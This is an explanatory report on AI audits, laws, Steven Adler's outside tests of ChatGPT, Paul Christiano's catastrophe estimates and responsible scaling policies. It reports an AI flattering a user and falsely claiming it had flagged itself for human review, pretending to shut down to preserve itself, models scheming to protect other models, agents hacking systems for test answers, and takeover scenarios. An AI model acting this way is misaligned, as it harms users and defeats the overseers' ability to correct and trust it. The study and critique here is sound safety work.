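In March 2025 Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined the White House's science office, proposed that private organisations take on much of the governance of AI. Brundage commented on a shared copy of Ball's blog post, Ball replied to some of the comments, and Brundage published the exchange as *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. Brundage found the idea appealing, partly because it might survive in the political climate of the time, but they reached no conclusion, and he wasn't sure he agreed with all of his own comments. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general approach but sees limits in how it handles transformative AI, liability, and work that governments treat as a security matter. Market pressure would presumably do little to restrain a secret military project, because it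 has no customers or insurers.

Ball now advises AVERI and co-wrote its paper, which proposes that private firms perform the audits because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology. Governments would approve the standards and back a body, similar to the one the United States created after Enron, that could strip bad auditors of their accreditation. The paper also warns against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit.

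The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. The code requires outside evaluations only if the company can find qualified assessors, so the shortage of auditors weakens this requirement. When Brundage commented on the second draft in January 2025, he thought big companies could mostly meet its most demanding requirements, but added that this "doesn't mean all is well". A year later, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, and Brundage was still concerned that companies might have to produce paperwork that does little to manage risk.

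### Laws and promises in late 2026

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to require annual outside audits of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the audit requirement covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and companies must publish redacted reports.

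The act is strongest on evidence. Besides the audits, it requires large developers to let staff report problems anonymously, and Illinois Senate Democrats say that companies must disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger. The act is weaker on standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits compare companies with their own safety frameworks. The incentives are also weak, because the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company covered by the audit rule, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue and about what AVERI's authors think one AAL-2 audit costs. Developers also hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement those authors most want to replace.

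On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment of AI, neither of which requires labs to undergo an audit. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations" from January 2027, with requirements for their expertise, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Together, the bills could increase the number of competent auditors before Illinois starts requiring audits.

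Brundage's influence on these laws is hard to establish. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said it put into law a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, lists Brundage as a reviewer of its draft. This connects Brundage to the bill, but only slightly. The Illinois act followed AVERI's paper by six months and resembles it in some ways, but that doesn't show that the paper caused it.

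The federal government has relied on voluntary promises, such as the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for an external auditor and internal controls, according to the Associated Press. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which includes placing independent evaluators inside the labs, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) notes. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to doing this and that Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who work inside a lab could see problems as they develop, which an annual audit can't do. But the company can also remove them, so their usefulness depends largely on whether they are free to publish findings it dislikes.

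## Testing ChatGPT from outside the company

An auditor can look inside an AI company only if the company agrees. Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, spent part of 2025 finding out how much he could learn without that agreement. He ran his own tests on ChatGPT and read one very long conversation that a user let him study. He found bad behaviour fairly easily but had no way to measure how often it happens.

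### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

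OpenAI traces the problem to training. In the last stage, the model writes answers to prompts, several *reward signals* score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

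A made-up example shows how that can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the honest reply. If the thumbs ratings get 40% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.68 overall and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. With these numbers, that happens whenever the thumbs ratings get more than a third of the weight.

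OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes in combination, not just the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have caused the flattery. It had tested each change separately and liked the results. It also saw cases where the memory feature, which carries information about a user from one chat to the next, made the flattery worse.

OpenAI's checks before launch were poor, and none of them tested for sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users had reacted well. Their reaction was weak evidence, since OpenAI had just trained the model to be liked.

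Willison had found OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but he compared the longer account to a good engineering post-mortem. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the user numbers look good. In the first statement, it had also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it may help less with flattery, because some people may stay satisfied with it for a very long time.

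Adler first commented publicly the day before the rollback. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. He was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. Flattery is easy to spot, and users noticed it within a weekend. They would probably take much longer to notice a model that persuaded them to accept insecure code, something Adler's old team used to test for.

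On 8 May, Adler published his own tests in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), which he posted on LessWrong as sjadler. He asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the problem had really gone away. He called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "We're a long way from making AI behave." If he is right, OpenAI's promise to add the missing tests was sensible but won't be enough, because a company can find a problem through testing and still not know how to fix it. Unlike OpenAI's staff, Adler could test only the replacement, because the faulty version was no longer available to him.

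Eight days before the rollout, Adler had proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models. The episode only partly supports his proposal. With more time, the testers who thought the model felt off might have worked out why, but running the same tests for more weeks would have produced the same good scores.

### The Brooks conversation

Flattery can do far more damage over weeks than in a single reply. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. That averages about 14 hours a day if it lasted three weeks, which is how long Nolan says Brooks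 was paranoid, or 10 if it lasted roughly a month, as Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

Brooks had doubts, but he took them to the system that had misled him. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, most of them doctors, report that he kept asking ChatGPT for confirmation, and that it told him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. He finally stopped believing in it with help from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

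The New York Times first reported Brooks's story. Adler then got Brooks's permission to study the full transcript, and published his analysis in October 2025. He wanted to know whether OpenAI could have noticed what was happening, so he ran the transcript through *classifiers*, programs that judge whether text has a particular trait. OpenAI had built these classifiers in research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made them public. According to Landymore, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique.

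These percentages come from a conversation already known to have gone wrong. A useful assistant also agrees with people a good deal in ordinary chats. To find out whether the classifiers would have singled Brooks out, someone would have to run them on ChatGPT's ordinary traffic, which only OpenAI can do. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn. If one in a thousand had a conversation that scored as high as his, OpenAI would have had 800,000 people to look into every week. Its staff couldn't read that many transcripts, but software could easily show each of those users a warning.

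Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". An outsider can't be sure of that, and Landymore says only that OpenAI hasn't announced that it uses them. Still, nobody stepped in for three weeks, so either the classifiers weren't running or nobody acted on their results. OpenAI also left monitoring tools unused in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, though Adler had urged AI companies in April 2025 to monitor how they use their own models internally.

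ChatGPT's false claims about reporting itself to OpenAI, near the end of the conversation, disturbed Adler most. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, he demanded that it report itself to the company. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". In fact, ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Adler knew this from his time at OpenAI, but the replies were so insistent that he began to wonder whether the company had added the ability since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it hadn't.

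Brooks also wrote directly to OpenAI's support staff more than once, describing the harm to his mental health and including excerpts from the conversation. The replies were mostly generic, and some explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him by. Adler found no sign that support staff had passed the case to the team responsible for user safety. This is the most damaging part of the study because it doesn't depend on a classifier.

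Adler's modest remedies are for OpenAI to staff its support teams properly, use the safety tools it already has, and nudge people to end long chats and start new ones. Starting a new chat makes technical sense because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so hundreds of thousands of words of agreement make further agreement more likely. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. It told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved its responses to people in distress and begun encouraging breaks during long sessions. A break is less useful than a new chat, because the model still bases its replies on the earlier conversation when the person returns.

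### Pretending to shut down

Adler's best-known experiment, from June 2025, tested whether ChatGPT would put its own survival ahead of a user's safety. He set up role-plays in which ChatGPT was software that someone relied on to stay safe, such as a monitor for a scuba diver's vital signs, a tool to help a diabetic manage their blood sugar, an autopilot, or an adviser to soldiers on a battlefield. ChatGPT could either replace itself with safer software or only pretend to. According to Audacy's *ChatGPT could self preserve even at the risk of it's user*, it made the replacement in some simulations and pretended in others, leaving the user at risk.

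Adler thinks a model might do this because surviving helps with many other goals. For this reason, he told the Guardian in October 2025, he would expect models to have a "survival drive" by default unless developers try very hard to avoid it, according to Slashdot.

ChatGPT may instead have been playing a part. Adler's scenarios offered it deception as one of two options, and fiction is full of computers that refuse to be switched off. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes this objection to a different shutdown test. Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then showed it a company email about plans to replace it because the company had lost interest in renewable energy. The email also described how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. It isn't surprising for a model to follow that many hints.

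Later research partly supports the objection. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published work suggesting that earlier results of this kind came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming fell almost to zero. But Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) also describes an experiment led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown, even though her prompts didn't mention protecting anything. The models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents they found during the task.

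It makes no difference to a diver whether the software on their wrist has a survival drive or is imitating one from a novel, but it matters to engineers, who would fix the two problems differently. It also matters to anyone estimating how often the behaviour would occur in real use, where nobody offers the software a choice between honesty and pretence. Adler's mixed results suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the situation, so neither the bad cases nor the good ones are a reliable guide to other situations.

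How a tester accesses a model can also change the result. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it used the API, a connection for software developers, and warned that many of its findings wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and safety filters. But memory and very long chats can make ChatGPT behave worse than the model alone.

### The *New York Times* essay

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" around ChatGPT and would soon allow erotic content for age-verified adults. Two weeks later, Adler asked in a New York Times essay how anyone outside the company was supposed to know that the issues had been mitigated.

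Adler told WIRED that in 2021 his team at OpenAI discovered that an uncomfortable amount of GPT-3's traffic was turning into sexual fantasies, as GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* reports. In the essay, which DT Next's *Moral hazard* reprints in adapted form, he explains that his team worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself. They thought sexual conversations could be dangerous for people who were already struggling, and they had no good way to manage this, so they decided that erotica would have to wait. Adler accepted that things might have changed since then. But according to Futurism, he had "major questions" about whether OpenAI had fixed the mental health problems, and wrote that it should "show its work" if it had good reason to think so, adding that "people deserve more than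 just a company's word".

OpenAI had already defended the plan before the essay came out. It told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages, and would treat anyone it wasn't sure about as under 18. Altman wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". Adler's team hadn't wanted to police anyone's morals either. Age checks are a good answer to worries about children, but they don't protect lonely or manic adults, and they wouldn't have helped Brooks, who was 47.

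The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI published some of the evidence Adler wanted. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI also reported a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a number that was bound to produce bad headlines, but readers can't check it. Georgetown Law (2025) complains that OpenAI doesn't describe in detail how it identified problem conversations or explain why it left out conditions such as addiction. OpenAI also didn't commit to updating the figures regularly, and it warned that future measurements might not be comparable with these. If its method changes, outsiders won't be able to tell whether harm has gone down.

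In an earlier post, which Raicu quotes, Adler wrote that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Even accurate figures can therefore mislead if the company picks which ones to release. Georgetown Law wants companies to promise publicly that they will release the results of safety tests, including tests for sycophancy, before each launch. This would make selective publication harder. If OpenAI had made this promise in April 2025, it would have had to admit that it had no sycophancy results to release. Independent auditors with access to internal records could also check the numbers.

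### How common the behaviour is

Adler's studies are good evidence that certain behaviours exist, but they don't show how many people are affected. A single transcript is enough to prove that ChatGPT can falsely claim to have reported itself, and a single role-play is enough to refute the claim that it would never deceive a user to avoid replacement. Adler chose Brooks's conversation because it had gone badly wrong, and he designed the role-plays to provoke bad behaviour. Both are reasonable ways to look for a problem, but the resulting percentages are useless as estimates for ordinary users.

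The published figures on this subject are easy to confuse because they are percentages of very different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 85% | ChatGPT's messages to Brooks that showed unwavering agreement | Adler, using OpenAI's classifiers |
| At least 17 | Reported cases, by October 2025, of people becoming delusional after long chatbot conversations | Researchers whom Nolan cites |
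| 0.07% | ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | OpenAI |
| 0.01% | ChatGPT messages with such signs | OpenAI |
| 38% and 25% | Conversations with Claude about spirituality, and about relationships, in which Claude was sycophantic | Anthropic, as quoted by Willison in May 2026 |

OpenAI's 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people a week, far more than the 17 cases that reached the press or researchers. The 17 are certainly an undercount, but OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been manic or psychotic without ChatGPT. Adler's argument depends on how many people ChatGPT made worse, which can't be determined from either figure. To estimate that, OpenAI would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use ChatGPT, or who used a less agreeable version.

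Outsiders can't get even the simpler figures on their own. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of a crisis, a researcher who read 10,000 randomly chosen messages would expect to find one, and would have roughly a 37% chance of finding none. They would need several hundred thousand messages to learn much about how well ChatGPT responds, and those conversations are private. Anthropic could produce its figures on sycophancy because it has the conversations. Its results also suggest that an overall average would hide large differences between subjects, because sycophancy was much worse in conversations about spirituality and relationships.

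### Later work and retired models

Adler has since moved towards asking for inside access, co-writing the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor allowed to sample real conversations, under suitable privacy rules, could find out what Adler was unable to learn from outside the company.

The versions he studied are now out of date. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, and by October 2025 it was describing the model in Brooks's conversation as an earlier one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 800,000 people, were still using it every day. Some were furious, partly because they found its successor cold, and users like them had already persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o once. A company that trains its models on what users like will keep facing this problem, because the people most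 attached to a flattering model are the most likely to complain when it is withdrawn.

Adler's experiments also become harder to check when the company retires a model, because other researchers can no longer rerun the tests on it. They can try the same scenarios on newer models, but a different result wouldn't show that Adler was wrong about the old one.

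## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability by counting past cases, whereas Adler could collect examples of the behaviour that worried him. Many researchers still give a number, often called *p(doom)*, and journalists repeat it. Christiano's *My views on “doom”* (2023) is more useful than most such estimates because it gives separate probabilities for different disasters.

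### Three disasters and how they overlap

Christiano gives a probability for each of three events:

- *AI takeover*, 22%. AI systems govern the world, and they don't share people's values or care much about helping them. He gives 15% to takeover by systems that people build and 7% to takeover by smarter systems that AI builds later.
- *Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI*, 20%. "Powerful" means able to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11%, and other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, for 9%.
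- *Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years*, 46%. This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

The three figures add up to 88%, but that total is meaningless because it counts some futures two or three times. Sorting the same numbers into outcomes that can't happen together gives this:

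| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Irreversible damage without takeover | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| No irreversible damage | – | 54% | 54% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Christiano gives an 11% probability that AI kills most people, 20% that most people die for any reason, 22% that people lose control in an AI takeover, and 46% that the future goes permanently wrong. Any of these could fairly be reported as his probability of "doom". In his estimates, half of the takeovers leave most people alive, and slightly more than half of the ruined futures, 24 of the 46 percentage points, involve no takeover. He told the podcast *Bankless* 10–20%, according to Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, but that figure was for a takeover in which many or most people die.

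The table simplifies his views. His estimates for deaths have a ten-year limit, but his estimate for takeover does not. When a reader pointed this out, he replied that nearly all the takeover risk falls within the ten years. He also admitted that he had treated the death of most people as roughly equivalent to extinction. A war that killed five billion people might not permanently ruin the future. If humanity recovered in a third of such cases, his 46% estimate would fall to 43%.

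In December 2021, Christiano had given an expected loss rather than a probability. He told Filan (2021) that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse "in expectation", which means the probability of failure multiplied by how much would be lost. This is compatible with the 22% estimate, since a 22% chance of losing nine tenths of the future's value is an expected loss of about 20%.

### Why he thinks takeover is possible

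Christiano expects machines to eventually do almost all important mental work. If they want something that people don't, he told Filan, it would be as if every human had ten bad employees. Firing them would be hard because nobody else could do the work as efficiently. By the time people were sure things had gone wrong, the machines might also control whatever people needed to replace them, including most of the armies that matter. He thought people would probably understand less and less of what was going on, and would give orders without finding out why nothing happened. He didn't picture a dramatic battle.

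In Patel's 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano described two ways that AI systems could develop the wrong goals. A model might learn to pursue the reward it gets in training and then seize control of whatever provides it. Or a model might pick up some unrelated goal, behave well during training because it detects that it is in training, and stop once behaving well no longer serves that goal. He expected reward-seeking to cause trouble sooner, and thought GPT-4 could already produce weak examples of it.

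The Hugging Face break-in fits the reward-seeking story much better, since the agents were looking for test answers. Christiano used it as evidence in three lectures in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that the break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome or have any ambition to take over completely.

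### Why his figure isn't higher

*Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises Christiano's reasons for starting from optimism. He argues that there can't be many things that each reduce the future's value by 10%, or there would be no value left, so anyone who proposes a new one should have to argue for it. He also thinks developers will obviously try to build AI that does what they want. The second argument is stronger, because the first relies on a low starting probability for typical candidate causes of disaster, and a technology that could replace all human labour is hardly typical.

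In December 2022 Christiano discussed these questions in writing with Gabriel Alfour of the alignment company Conjecture. Alfour was much more pessimistic. He argued that researchers get poor feedback on abstract problems such as alignment, and that techniques that work in the laboratory will fail once AI systems operate in the open world. Christiano replied that researchers can provoke dangerous behaviour in weaker models and measure whether a fix works. He thought it more likely than not that researchers could also study deception in the laboratory if AI systems turn out to deceive their trainers.

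Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about how AI companies and AI systems would behave. Christiano predicted that 5–50% of AI investment would go to alignment, and that in a typical bad scenario concern about the risk would delay development by one or two years. Alfour expected 1–5%, and doubted that the money would buy much useful research. Christiano expected AI systems to attempt takeovers and fail, which would alarm the leading labs into slowing down. Alfour thought a system would wait to attempt a takeover until it was strong enough to succeed.

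In 2026, AI has behaved more as Christiano expected, while companies have behaved more as Alfour expected. OpenAI's agents broke into real systems long before they could have taken over anything, although they were looking for test answers, not attempting a takeover. OpenAI then paused some of its training, but the industry has not slowed down by anything close to a year. In November Christiano was still urging labs to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano – We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026). If his 22% assumed a delay of a year or two, it was probably too low.

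### Takeover without mass death, and ruin without takeover

Christiano thinks AI systems would have little reason to kill everyone. He told Patel that they could cripple humanity's ability to fight and take almost everything people own while killing only a small fraction of them. They might still kill most people in a war, especially a biological one, or by wrecking the ecosystems people depend on. But he expects AI systems to want a mix of things, and a slight preference for not murdering anyone might be enough to save most people. This is the weakest part of his case, since nobody knows what such systems would want, and the 50–50 odds he gave are roughly what someone with no information would give.

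Most of the non-takeover futures he fears result from the speed of change. If AI packs centuries of change into a few years, it also brings forward the wars those centuries would have contained. He told Filan that one could blame AI for such a war just as one could blame the industrial revolution for a nuclear war.

Christiano also worries about how people will decide what they want once machines do much of the thinking. A society that talked itself into something terrible would be happy with it, so nobody would ask to try again. The fear is reasonable, but it's hard to see how anyone could estimate its probability. A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post that charts his estimates, raised the same difficulty. The commenter argued that an immortal dictator with total power would clearly be bad, but whether the damage was irreversible would depend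 on the dictator's psychology over a very long time. Such a future fits neither "good" nor "irreversibly messed up".

Christiano doesn't claim expertise on any of these questions. He says that only his 15% estimate of the chance that AI systems built by people will take over has much to do with his job, and he doesn't recommend deferring even to that.

### The 2023 timeline

Christiano's best-known timeline also comes from his 2023 interview with Patel, who asked about AI capable of building a *Dyson sphere*, a hypothetical structure that captures a star's energy. Christiano took this to mean capturing roughly a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. People often quote these figures as a forecast of AGI, but he thought AI would need to be doing human jobs a couple of years before it could build a Dyson sphere.

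He worked through the 2030 figure aloud. He gave a 50% chance that a model about two generations after GPT-4 would be smart enough, and a 50% chance that it could take over jobs without much more engineering. Together these gave 25%, which he lowered to account for deliberate slowdowns, clumsy deployment and the chance that nobody would build such a model in time. While doing this, he noticed that the same reasoning gave about 60% for 2040, not 40%, and said he didn't know which he would endorse on reflection. He called all the numbers "pretty made up" and said they were already six to nine months old.

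In 2021, Paul Christiano put the chance of AI that does most human work much faster and takes most jobs at 5–10% within ten years and about 25% within twenty. By November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government at one in three within a year, if nobody slows down. In that interview, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he said his most obvious mistake had been to expect slower progress.

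### Objections to putting numbers on it

Such figures are extremely rough. Christiano says that his answer might be 33%, 50% or 66% depending on the day, and that readers should treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". One way to apply this literally is to round every figure to 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or 100%, which turns his 20%, 22% and 46% all into 30%. The difference between 20% and 22% is meaningless, and the 46% has to be larger than the 22% only because a ruined future includes takeover by definition.

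Agreement between forecasters can also mislead. One reader who replied to the post estimated a 24% chance of takeover, close to Christiano's 22%. The reader set aside a third of the probability for outcomes that fit no category and a tenth of the rest for disasters caused by misuse, then gave AI a 40% chance of taking over before anyone solved alignment in the remaining cases (0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.24). But the reader thought the match mostly showed how little information such numbers contain.

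Nobody can check how well calibrated these estimates are. Forecasters usually earn trust by making hundreds of predictions, so that others can check whether things they called 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. An AI takeover would happen at most once. If it never happens, someone who said 10% will have given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who said 22% will have given it 78%, so the evidence would barely favour the lower estimate, by a ratio of 1.15 to 1.

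Christiano replies that he uses the numbers to communicate what he believes, and that he has no calibrated model behind them. This is a good defence as long as people use them that way. "A serious risk" could mean 2% or 60%, and two people might use the phrase for years without noticing that they disagree. One commenter on his post put the chance of disaster above 95% if policy failed. Christiano answered that his figure for takeover with no policy effort was about 50%, and that he had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. The numbers made it clear that they disagreed about how hard the technical problem is.

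Differing definitions make the estimates harder to compare. In March 2023 Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed figures from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. The list gives no shared definition, with a note that one figure answers only "a somewhat related question", so some of the spread must reflect differences in what people meant. Defining the event, as Christiano does, removes much of this ambiguity.

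The hardest objection to answer is that these estimates mix facts about AI with guesses about what people will do. Christiano's main figures assume that people will try to prevent a disaster. In his replies to readers, he put the chance of takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% overall. He therefore expects people's efforts to remove most of the danger, and a forecaster who agreed with him entirely about the technology but expected less of governments and companies would give a much higher figure. If a warning led people to prevent a disaster, the forecast would also look wrong. The best remedy is to give separate estimates for different responses, though Christiano cautions that "no effort" isn't a fully coherent idea, because companies want products that work and would make some effort anyway.

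### Estimates from 2026

Christiano's newer figures are also conditional. In the lectures, he defined takeover as AI systems being in control, with anyone who tried to stop them as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He sees a "high risk" of this within three years. He says that no model or comparable set of past events can quantify this risk, but that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip".

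That is almost the same as the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort, but he now thinks there is far less time. In September 2026 he warned of losing control "in the very near term", and in November he told Patel that the danger over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", or significantly more if developers rushed ahead.

The media also changed his statements when repeating them. He told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Antena 3's Romanian report, *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, changed this in its headline to the stronger claim that they would most likely die in an AI accident. If AI had a 25% chance of killing someone and no other cause exceeded 20%, AI would be the most likely cause of death, but that person would still have a 75% chance of dying of something else.

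Irving puts the probability of human extinction at roughly 50%. That is more than four times the 11% Christiano gave in 2023 for most people dying through takeover, even though extinction is a narrower event. Part of the gap may come from timing, since Irving sets no deadline. Hubinger puts the probability of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Antena 3 reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers 10% not unreasonable, while the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible route to extinction in the near term.

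Kokotajlo's latest estimate, given in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), is a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, a more sceptical AI researcher, gives about 20%. Both estimates are about what AI will be able to do. A catastrophe would also require such systems to treat people badly, and Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about that too, including how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

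## Responsible scaling policies and how they held up

Christiano's estimates depend heavily on what companies do once their models become dangerous. A *responsible scaling policy* (RSP) is a company's advance promise about what it will do. "Scaling" means training ever larger models, and the policy states which abilities would make further scaling too risky without more protection. Anthropic published its first RSP in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within a few months. Christiano had been refining and promoting the idea, and he defended it in an October 2023 essay.

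### From threshold to pause

An RSP of the original kind works in four steps:

1. The company names a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a model much more dangerous.
2. It tests its models regularly to see whether they have reached the threshold.
3. If a model has reached it, the company must add a particular set of protections.
4. If the protections aren't ready, the company pauses training or release until they are.

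Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a model reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The quickest tests measure what the model knows about biology. The protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and security measures that make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also included a general promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

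Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without getting a clear answer from the second step. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low. But a model can pass them and still be little help to someone trying to build a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic treated the doubt as a reason to add the protections, and because it could add them, it didn't need to pause.

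### Christiano's argument

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano starts from the premise that AI developers aren't prepared for very powerful systems. He says they don't understand such systems well enough to deploy them without considerable risk, and lack the security and internal controls even to train them safely. He thinks that if protections never improved, the only question would be when to stop. But he considers the risk in 2023 low enough for a company to continue if it has a good plan for detecting and responding to rising danger.

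He thought RSPs would create urgency, because a company that has to stop at a stated threshold needs to finish its protections before it gets there. A general promise to be safe doesn't commit a company to anything specific. He thought this specificity also made a pause more likely. A good policy would state the conditions for one, so that the company could plan for it and outsiders could argue about whether the conditions were strict enough.

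He also expected RSPs to make regulation easier by showing lawmakers what companies already do, giving everyone practice with the procedures, and making it seem legitimate to demand serious precautions. He wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

He didn't think responsible scaling policies could replace regulation, because some companies would never adopt a voluntary policy, nobody would adequately oversee those that did, and the public should demand more safety than companies are likely to offer. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He accepted that a long, enforced, worldwide pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk further, but considered it costly and politically difficult. He was less sure about pausing large training runs only in the West, because chips would keep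 accumulating, allowing faster progress later, and development might move to countries with laxer rules.

### A tenfold cut in risk

Christiano claimed that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, could cut risk dramatically, "perhaps a 10x reduction". He reasoned that people would probably see strong signs of dangerous abilities before a catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would then lead companies either to manage the danger or to stop. He added that the remaining risk would be large, and that people could fairly object to calling a company "responsible" if it causes a 1% risk of extinction.

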